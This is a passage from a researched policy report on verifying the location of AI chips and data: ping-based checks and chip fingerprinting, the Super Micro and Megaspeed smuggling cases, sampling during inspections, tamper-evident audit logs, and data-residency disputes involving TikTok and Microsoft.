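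A capable adversary could interfere with this method of verifying location, for example by using private fibre that is less congested than the verifier expects. This mainly affects systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds rather than from the speed of light.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ping-based verification with its alternatives. Tavenner's interview of 30 October 2026 sets out the findings. The CSET team looked at five categories of method:

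- inspectors visiting the site
- owners mailing chips in for inspection
- inspection by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite, network-based and ping-based methods

They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough.

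Based on its published instructions, Fleet Intelligence seems closest to an inventory management tool, a category that fails CSET's test. If Nvidia also times signed replies from each chip, at least part of the system would count as ping-based. Nvidia would then have to show that the location in an audit report comes from the timing and not from the operator's label. BIS would also depend on Nvidia to run the landmarks honestly. Nvidia is not neutral, because it earns money from selling the chips, though the legal risk of helping smugglers gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

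CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This strongly supports using pings as the routine check, if the scenarios cover realistic costs and detection rates. An inspection can still provide better evidence than a ping, because an inspector can see the chip, check its serial number and ask where the missing ones are.

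CSET therefore concludes that ping-based verification with a small number of physical inspections would probably be most effective. Nvidia's plan is similar. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. But Nvidia sends the inspectors itself, so these checks are not equivalent to BIS inspections.

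Feldgoise says ping-based verification has serious limitations. According to the account in Voltgrid News, it cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart or show who is using a chip. It could deter smuggling by making smugglers spend money to get around it, but Feldgoise says the size of that effect is unknowable.

### If someone extracts the key

The timing is only useful if the signature comes from the right chip. Relaying the nonce to a chip in another country adds delay, but an adversary who has extracted the chip's key could have a decoy in the approved country sign the nonce instead. The reply would be valid and on time while the real chip was elsewhere.

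Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with laboratory equipment may be able to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, since Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to resist advanced physical attacks. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors, not Nvidia GPUs, so it doesn't show that Nvidia keys are as easy to get. A smuggler would also have to extract a separate key for every chip, which may be too expensive for a small trader, though perhaps not for a state that wants thousands of GPUs.

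Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. In their test program, different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. The program takes a seed, a number that changes the timing of the race and therefore the fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the fingerprint it returns with the record. Each seed could be used only once, because the chip's owner could store the fingerprint and send it again.

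Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, or 480 runs in total. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs gave 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. The result is promising for a method that needs no new hardware, but picking a chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of millions. They also haven't established whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

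Speed is probably a bigger obstacle to proving location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An adversary who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres, measured along the fibre. That is farther than from Tokyo to Beijing. Timing a separate, quicker signed reply wouldn't solve this, because someone with a stolen key could produce that reply. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough, and they say that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the method.

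Recording the fingerprints would also take time. A daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to run the program on each chip for almost 12 hours before selling it. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours. Chips already in use have no recorded fingerprints, so someone would have to record them while the chips were still known to be with their rightful owners.

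Rajaraman and colleagues suggest building a 5G radio into the GPU's package, so that replies no longer pass through the operator's server. They have only simulated the timing, and a software update could not add the radio to existing chips.

### The dispute over feasibility and trust

Critics doubt that tracking can work at scale. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that chips are inside servers, often in opaque arrangements involving several companies, and that interpreting their locations would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation. The H100 prototype and the low cost estimate from IAPS are reasonable replies to the claim that the measurement itself is infeasible. Fleet Intelligence shows that an agent can report from more than 100,000 GPUs, but running a secure timing test on that many chips would be much harder, since some operators would want to deceive it. Following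 up the results also takes people. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, which is a reason to automate the first check but also limits how many leads BIS can pursue.

The security objection is that any channel for checking chips might become a way to attack or disable them. The CAIS Action Fund answers that a backdoor is hidden access, while location software could be open to inspection, under the owner's control and limited to channels that Nvidia already uses for managing fleets. This is a good answer for a simple signed reply, which doesn't need the power to change anything on the chip. But an owner who controls the software can also switch it off. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check needs. A neocloud might agree to report which country its GPUs are in but object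 to sending Nvidia a continuous record of how busy they are.

Foreign customers may not accept these assurances. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 to ask whether its products contained backdoors. Nvidia strongly denied that they did, and The Star links the questioning to American calls for location verification. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether mandatory mechanisms in chips would preserve global trust in US technology. UCLA professor John Villasenor told Marketplace that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI.

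Supporters reply that verification could make chips easier to export. Brass and Aarne argue that it would reduce the need for broad bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he worries about extra hurdles for honest customers but would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. This is one seller's view, and the benefit depends on BIS giving verified buyers easier access. Buyers who get nothing in return for verification have more reason to look for chips from another country.

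### The chip, the data and the user

The article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. A customer in a restricted country can also rent the GPU over the internet, and pings would still correctly place it in Singapore. To find out who is using it, a regulator would need the neocloud's customer records and a way to check them.

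A GPU's location doesn't show where the data is stored. A GPU holds model weights in memory while it runs the model, but the stored copies are on other equipment, possibly in another country. Fleet Intelligence's integrity check covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, so a pass doesn't show which model is running.

The owner could use chip location as evidence of data location by combining it with the key-release design described earlier. The key service could release the weights key only to attested GPUs that measurements from an independent landmark had recently shown to be in an approved country. If the keys in those chips were secure, the owner would have good evidence of where the weights were when the GPUs decrypted them. An unencrypted copy could still exist elsewhere.

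## Inspections and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Sending someone to look is the most direct way to find out whether a server is in a building. Physical inspection was one of only two methods that met all of CSET's criteria for tracking chips, and an inspector can also see things a remote test can't detect, such as who controls physical access. But in one recent case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers stocked a warehouse with fake servers to deceive auditors. In another, Nvidia met resistance when it tried to inspect a large customer in Southeast Asia, and investigators are still trying to establish whether that customer's chips went to China.

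### What a visit can establish

An inspector usually compares a list of equipment with what is in the building, so the source of the list matters as much as the visit. If the list comes from the manufacturer's shipping records, a server that never arrived will show up as missing, but if it comes from the owner's own inventory, the owner can leave the missing servers off and the list will still match the building.

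Even a good match shows only that the hardware was there on the day of the visit, and it gives little evidence of what data the hardware holds. A visit can also make a machine's attestation more credible if the inspector can confirm that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer, an American company, builds servers that contain Nvidia's GPUs. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that charges three people linked to the company with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

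Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang arranged for a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

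Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers everything it bought, though some reports treat it as the value of the diverted servers alone. The Department of Justice gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China. An annual inspection could easily have fallen outside those few weeks.

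Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. Chang allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

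The reports of dummy servers accurately describe the charges. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants placed thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. It published photographs of some of the replicas, taken at a warehouse in connection with a Super Micro audit in August 2025. The conspirators allegedly reused some replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection, which the summary of the indictment dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, including using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

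### Where the case stands

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including the three conspiracies (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

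Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive has since said that the accused deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

Sun's plea makes it much more likely that something like the alleged scheme took place. It doesn't settle the case against Liaw, which no jury has heard.

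Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If these charges and the American ones are right, a manufacturer's own staff can help smugglers, so its audits are less independent than they look.

### What is documented about Megaspeed

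Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Kondi also found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Much less is established about Megaspeed than about Super Micro. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Malaysia is checking whether chips that Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, brought into the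 country later left it (Reuters, *Malaysia says it is investigating if any chips linked to SpeedMatrix*, 2026). On 24 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it advanced chips (Deutscher, *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, 2026). The listing restricts future sales but doesn't prove where the earlier chips went.

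Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's own checks to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), Huang said that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not ship to. Huang could not immediately say whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns.

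Resistance to inspection is evidence of a problem, but not proof. A company with missing chips would be more likely to refuse to open boxes than an honest one, but an honest company might also refuse because of the cost or to protect its customers' confidentiality.

It is unclear when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. The News International gives June 2025. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that Teter told House investigators he ordered the block in October 2025. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. If so, Megaspeed may have been able to keep buying Nvidia's chips from them afterward.

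Huang's statements about diversion became more cautious within two days. On 1 December he told two House committees that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he wrote: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that the second statement is only about what Huang believed at the time, so it could be true even if investigators found diversion. Neither statement is strong evidence of where the chips are, because Huang didn't cite an inspection that had accounted for them.

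Huang was more direct about smuggling in general, telling senators that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Asked whether Nvidia knows the location of every export-controlled GPU it has sold, Teter answered "Every one? No", according to the transcript quoted in *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026). This is unsurprising for a company that has sold millions of GPUs, often through other firms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many chips someone had tried to find. A clerical error could plausibly explain 50 chips missing from a full count of 50,000, but if 50 were missing from a random sample of 200, about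 a quarter of the whole stock would probably be missing too.

### How many servers to check

An inspector rarely has time to examine every server, but a random sample can show that some are missing. Suppose a site should have 2,000 servers and 100 of them, or 5%, are missing. The inspector picks 60 at random from the shipping list and asks to see each one. The probability that all 60 are present is about 0.95^60, or a little under 5%, so the check finds at least one missing server about 95% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to testing random blocks of a stored file.

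Small gaps are harder to find. If only 20 of the 2,000 servers were missing, the inspector would have about a 46% chance of finding a gap with a sample of 60, and would need to check about 280 to raise that to 95%.

In the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total. If a fifth of Company-1's servers were missing, a random sample of 14 would include at least one missing server about 95% of the time. The audits therefore needed other improvements more than a bigger sample.

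The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the sample, because a host who chooses which 60 servers to bring out will bring out real ones. The sample also can't show what is in boxed units if the inspector can't open them. So the resistance Huang described matters even if Megaspeed let Nvidia see everything else.

The inspector must also be able to tell a real server from a replica. Suppose replicas stand in for the 100 missing servers, and the inspector has a 10% chance of recognising each one examined. Inspecting the sample of 60 would then expose the fraud only about 26% of the time. An inspector who can't recognise replicas at all could examine all 2,000 servers and find nothing wrong.

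### Looking inside the box

A serial number on a sticker doesn't prove which chip is in the server. The inspector can check the chip itself by switching the server on, having each GPU sign a nonce, as in a ping check, and comparing the signing key with the manufacturer's records. A non-working replica can't sign the nonce. Before the test, the inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks so that a more elaborate replica can't relay the nonce to a real GPU elsewhere.

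This takes far more work than reading labels. Servers of this kind often contain eight GPUs, so a sample of 60 servers means authenticating 480 chips, and boxed servers would need unpacking, power and cooling. Checking only one GPU in each server would save time but would not detect whether someone had removed the other seven.

Advance notice makes deception easier. Sun and the other broker allegedly prepared the replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection, and a surprise visit would have given them less time. But American officials generally can't enter a warehouse in another country without permission. The seller could make short-notice visits a condition of the contract. If a buyer refused, the seller would at least have reason for suspicion before shipping the chips.

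### Who pays the inspector

Super Micro's auditors were checking a customer that had spent billions of dollars with the company. The compliance team still raised concerns, but executives who wanted the sales could allegedly interfere with the audits.

Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest when it inspects its own customers. Megaspeed's case also involved a personal conflict, because Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

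Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could still have value even though Megaspeed commissioned it, since companies also pay for their own financial audits. It would be much more convincing if the firm used Nvidia's shipping records, authenticated the chips and let BIS recheck a random sample.

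*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses using independent auditors accredited by BIS. No such system exists yet. An auditor who could lose accreditation would have a reason to be strict. That incentive would be stronger if BIS assigned the auditor, since an exporter who could choose might look for a lenient one.

### The measures IAPS proposes

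Because on-site inspections are expensive, IAPS recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. Company-1's purchases would presumably have qualified, since it was an intermediary buying billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers. IAPS considers video inspections cheaper but easier to stage, and warns that AI could generate a false video feed. The replicas described in the indictment might have passed a video inspection without AI-generated footage, since they were allegedly built to fool people who saw them in person.

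Delay-based checks, the ping method described earlier, would have exposed a replica that was supposed to be running, because a replica could not have signed a reply. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers, so it would have had an innocent explanation for why they did not reply. One solution would be to treat long storage as grounds for a visit. AI chips lose value as newer ones appear, so an honest buyer has little reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes.

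IAPS also proposes checking buyers before a sale, using corporate filings to look for hidden owners and business records to see whether the declared use makes sense. The allegedly false leases show how a buyer might try to pass such a check, and a call to the landlord might have exposed them. These checks can't show where the chips go after delivery.

Like CSET, IAPS suggests combining delay-based checks with inspections, which would still have to be done in person. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS expects the bureau to be short of resources even with that money, so exporters or outside auditors would probably have to carry out many of the inspections.

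## Audit logs and data-residency promises at TikTok and Microsoft

An inspector can confirm that a server is in a building today, but finding out whether someone copied its data last month requires records made at the time, which in the cloud are mostly audit logs. TikTok and Microsoft have both made detailed promises about European data. Regulators, courts and journalists have examined those promises and found several ways they can fall short.

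### What the logs record

An audit log lists events, each with a time, an account and an action. Some entries record changes to settings, such as creating a storage area, choosing its region or turning on automatic copying to another region. Others record activity on the data itself, such as an account reading, changing or copying a particular file. Some providers also give customers a log of access by the provider's own staff, such as a support engineer opening a customer's files.

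Providers usually log changes to settings by default, but often leave file-level logging off because it produces far more entries and costs more. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, doesn't record who reads individual files in Amazon's main storage product unless the customer turns that on. A customer can have a complete history of the permissions on a file and no record of who downloaded it. In 2023 the US State Department discovered that Chinese hackers were reading its email by checking detailed logs it had paid Microsoft extra for, which many other customers didn't have.

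The provider's software writes nearly all of the entries in these audit logs. A hospital that suspects one of its own administrators can rely on them, because the administrator can't easily change what the provider recorded. But if the hospital suspects the provider, the logs are only the provider's own account. They may also omit events the customer can't see, such as internal backups or a technician removing a disk.

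### Hash chains and published log heads

A provider can make its log tamper-evident, so that others can detect later changes. The usual method is a hash chain. Suppose a log has four entries:

1. 09:00: the provider stores a patient file in Frankfurt.
2. 09:10: a doctor's account opens the file.
3. 09:20: an administrator copies the file to Dublin.
4. 09:30: the administrator deletes the Dublin copy.

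The logging software hashes the first entry to get *h*₁. It then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so the second entry and *h*₁ give *h*₂, and so on up to the fourth entry and *h*₄. The last hash, called the head of the log, depends on all four entries. At 10:00 the provider sends the head to the customer.

If someone later changes "Dublin" to "Frankfurt" in the third entry, *h*₃ and *h*₄ both change, and the log no longer matches the head the customer saved. Deleting or moving the entry has the same effect.

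Suppose that at 09:25 a second administrator copied the file to Singapore with a tool that doesn't write to the log. The log would still have the same four entries and the same head, so every check would pass. The chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since 10:00, but not that they were complete.

If the customer had not saved a copy of the head, the provider could alter the third entry, recalculate the later hashes and present a log that looked consistent. A provider that releases a head once an hour still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. It could also keep two versions of the log and send different heads to different customers, but this is much harder if the head is published where everyone can compare it. The public logs that browsers use to check website certificates work this way, but they arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that one entry is in a log of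 a million takes only about 20 hashes.

AWS CloudTrail can produce an hourly digest file containing the hashes of recent logs, which AWS signs and links to the previous digest. If an intruder took over a customer's account and edited the logs, the customer could detect the changes by checking the logs against the digests. But AWS holds the signing key, so customers would need to have kept their own copies of the digests to detect changes made by AWS itself.

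Two methods can reveal some missing log entries. Each machine can number its events before sending them to the central log, so if events 1, 2 and 4 arrive, event 3 is known to be missing. A company can also compare its log with a separate record. If the network equipment in Frankfurt shows a large transfer at 09:25 and the log has no matching entry, something is wrong. Both methods are good at finding an honest provider's mistakes, but a dishonest provider may also control the numbering and the network records, and could falsify them to hide a missing entry.

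### What an outside audit adds

Cloud providers often answer questions about their controls with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report assesses whether the company had suitable controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that the company has a working system for identifying and handling its risks. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifying body visits regularly during that time.

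These audits are useful because an auditor with professional obligations has looked at systems that customers can't visit. But the audited company chooses which services the audit covers, and a SOC 2 report doesn't have to include confidentiality or privacy. A customer who cares about residency should therefore check that the auditor tested the controls that keep data in its region.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a provider's staff made 10,000 requests for access to customer data in a year, and the auditor examines 25 at random. If 10% were improper, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one. If 1% were improper, the chance is about 22%. If only one was improper, the chance is 0.25%, although one request could be enough to copy a model's weights. The auditor also draws the sample from the provider's own records, so it can't include access that nobody logged.

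A clean audit is decent evidence that a company follows its procedures most of the time. It is much weaker evidence for an exclusivity claim, because a single exception can make that claim false.

### TikTok and the data in China

TikTok kept European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and staff of its Chinese parent, ByteDance, could access it from China. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened its inquiry after learning of this access through its regular supervision of TikTok, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

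The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, allows transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the European Commission has recognised as adequate. China is not one of them, so a company sending data there must show that the data will have protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok relied on extra safeguards and on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that commit the recipient to protecting the data.

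In a decision announced on 2 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection for data that staff opened from China. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified several Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, that differed materially from EU standards. It argued that these laws didn't apply to remote access.

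The DPC fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that neither named China nor explained that staff there could access data stored elsewhere. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if the company did not comply within six months.

TikTok was in violation because it had to prove that the data was protected and did not. The DPC did not have to find that Chinese authorities had obtained anyone's data. Customers usually apply a much less strict rule to a cloud provider, accepting its promise until someone shows it to be false.

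As described earlier, TikTok had also wrongly told the inquiry that no servers in China stored this data. It found the error in February 2025 and reported it in April, after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had sent its draft decision to other European regulators on 21 February. The final decision covers only remote access, but in it the DPC expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information, according to the regulator's own summary. On 4 July 2025 the DPC opened a second inquiry, into the storage itself. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, another law firm's summary, reports that this inquiry has included an on-site inspection at TikTok's offices.

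TikTok said it had found the data through its own monitoring, deleted it and informed the regulator. TikTok's disclosure is evidence of an honest error, because a company trying to hide the servers would have had little reason to mention them. The gap of about two months between discovery and disclosure is some evidence against an honest error. Deleting the data was a natural fix, but it also makes the regulator more dependent on TikTok's logs to establish how much data there was and who had opened it.

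The difference between opening data from within China and storing it there may be less clear than TikTok's statements implied, because a computer that displays a record has to hold at least a temporary copy. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* describes an order that covers any European data located in China "as a result of the Remote Access Solution", TikTok's system for opening data from there.

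### TikTok's appeal

TikTok appealed on 27 May 2025, arguing that the contract clauses and Project Clover, its programme of extra protections for European data, gave users protection equivalent to the EU's, according to a judgment of Ireland's High Court (2025). It had earlier warned that the decision would have far-reaching implications for other companies, The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025) reported. TikTok denies breaking the law, but nobody disputes that staff in China can open some European data remotely, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

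In November 2025 the High Court let the transfers continue during the appeal. One condition was that TikTok tell its users about the DPC's decision in clear language, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the harm to TikTok from a suspension almost impossible to quantify. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the Supreme Court left this arrangement in place.

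The High Court ruled on the appeal on 3 June 2026 and upheld both findings of violation. As Arthur Cox explains, the court held that a regulator doesn't have to study foreign law itself to examine whether a company's assessment of that law demonstrates what it is supposed to. But the court also found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover's measures, such as replacing names with codes, didn't justify a different remedy. It cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question of remedy back to the DPC. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* that TikTok can keep transferring data in the meantime.

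Stanciuc writes that the court left the €530 million fine standing, but McCann FitzGerald says it upheld only the power to impose fines and left the amount for a later judgment. The court's records list a separate judgment on the fines, Mulcahy (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner [Administrative Fines]*, dated 30 June. Two weeks later, Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, still described the appeal against the fine as undecided and expected guidance from the EU's highest court. The amount therefore seems to have been unsettled in mid-July.

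Some governments no longer think better safeguards are enough. In November 2026 Germany and Austria called for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business, citing access to data by the Chinese state (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok says the plan has no merit. Better logs would not address the two governments' concern, which is who can give orders to the people with access.

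### Microsoft's missing logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the security logs for several of its cloud services. Some of its monitoring agents, which collect events and upload them to a central log, failed to upload their data properly between 2 and 19 September, according to Microsoft's notice to customers, which Business Insider published. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* attributes the failure to a botched fix for another problem in log collection, and reports that some disruption lasted until early October.

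The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins; Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks; and Purview, which helps companies track sensitive data. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began restarting the agents periodically, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. The restarts made the logs more complete, though some entries arrived late.

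Microsoft vice president John Sheehan told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the fault by reversing a change to the service and had informed every affected customer. Microsoft also said the fault was unrelated to any security compromise. This explains why the records were missing but doesn't show what happened during the gap. A customer who searches for a suspicious sign-in on 10 September and finds nothing can't tell from the logs whether there was none or the agent failed to upload it.

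A hash chain on the central log would not have exposed this gap, because the missing events never reached that log. Numbering the events on each machine might have exposed it, if the agents assigned the numbers before they failed. Even a gap of minutes would matter to a verifier concerned about copying, because model weights can be transferred quickly over a fast link.

The incident seems to have been an ordinary software fault, and there is no evidence that Microsoft was hiding anything. But it shows that a well-resourced provider with the usual security certificates can lose records for weeks. A verifier who treats a missing entry as proof that nothing happened is assuming that the logging system worked the whole time.

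### The EU Data Boundary and logged access

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a commitment to store and process data from its main business cloud services within the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The company introduced the boundary in stages from January 2023 and completed it in February 2025, when it added data that customers provide during technical support.

The commitment has documented exceptions. Microsoft engineers outside Europe can work on European systems remotely, using restricted workstations, and the company may move some data abroad to investigate security threats. When an engineer near Seattle opens a German company's file, the access is technically much the same as when a ByteDance engineer in Beijing opens one, but the law treats them differently because the EU recognises US protections as adequate for companies that join an approved data-privacy scheme.

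Microsoft also sells Customer Lockbox, which lets customers approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see their data before the engineer gets access, and logs each decision. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, some emergencies and legal demands for data don't trigger a request. A customer with an empty Lockbox log can therefore conclude that no engineer used the normal procedure, but not that nobody has seen the data.

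### The French Senate testimony

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a handover had never happened.

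He also explained that Microsoft checks whether each such demand is valid, resists those it considers unfounded, and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer. If a demand is legally sound, Microsoft has to comply.

This answer follows from the US law described earlier, which applies to any data a provider controls. Microsoft could meet every commitment in the EU Data Boundary and still have to disclose a customer's files. A US court can also forbid a provider from telling the customer about a demand, which would then probably not appear in any log the customer can see.

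Carniaux's statement that this had never happened helps customers judge how likely disclosure is. A French ministry might reasonably accept a small risk for routine email and refuse it for defence plans. But the statement covers past demands, and the senator had asked for a guarantee about future ones.

Encryption can help if the customer keeps the key outside Microsoft's control, because Microsoft could then hand over only unreadable files. This works well for archives, but data that Microsoft's servers must process would also need confidential computing.

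### Israeli military data in European data centres

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Leaked documents suggested that by July Microsoft's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with a smaller amount in Ireland. The Guardian estimated that this was equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio.

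Microsoft could see without a timing test that the data was in the Netherlands, and how much space it took up, because it runs the data centres and charges for the storage. But it told The Guardian that it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians using its services. The newspaper's sources said staff knew more than this, and that engineers could have guessed what the material was. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

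Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had disabled some of the services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith also said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content.

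Most customers would not want their provider to inspect their data. A hospital doesn't want Microsoft's staff opening patient files to check that they are medical records. But a provider that doesn't look can accurately say where a customer's data is and have little idea what it is. Encryption and confidential computing leave the provider knowing even less about the data, because they are designed to hide it from the provider.

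The case also shows that a provider can learn enough to act without reading a customer's stored data. Microsoft relied on the volume stored, the services used and its messages with the customer. This information would be less useful for finding something small, such as a one-terabyte file of model weights. That file could look much like any other large encrypted file, and it would be less than a ten-thousandth of the amount reported in the Netherlands.

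### Sovereign clouds

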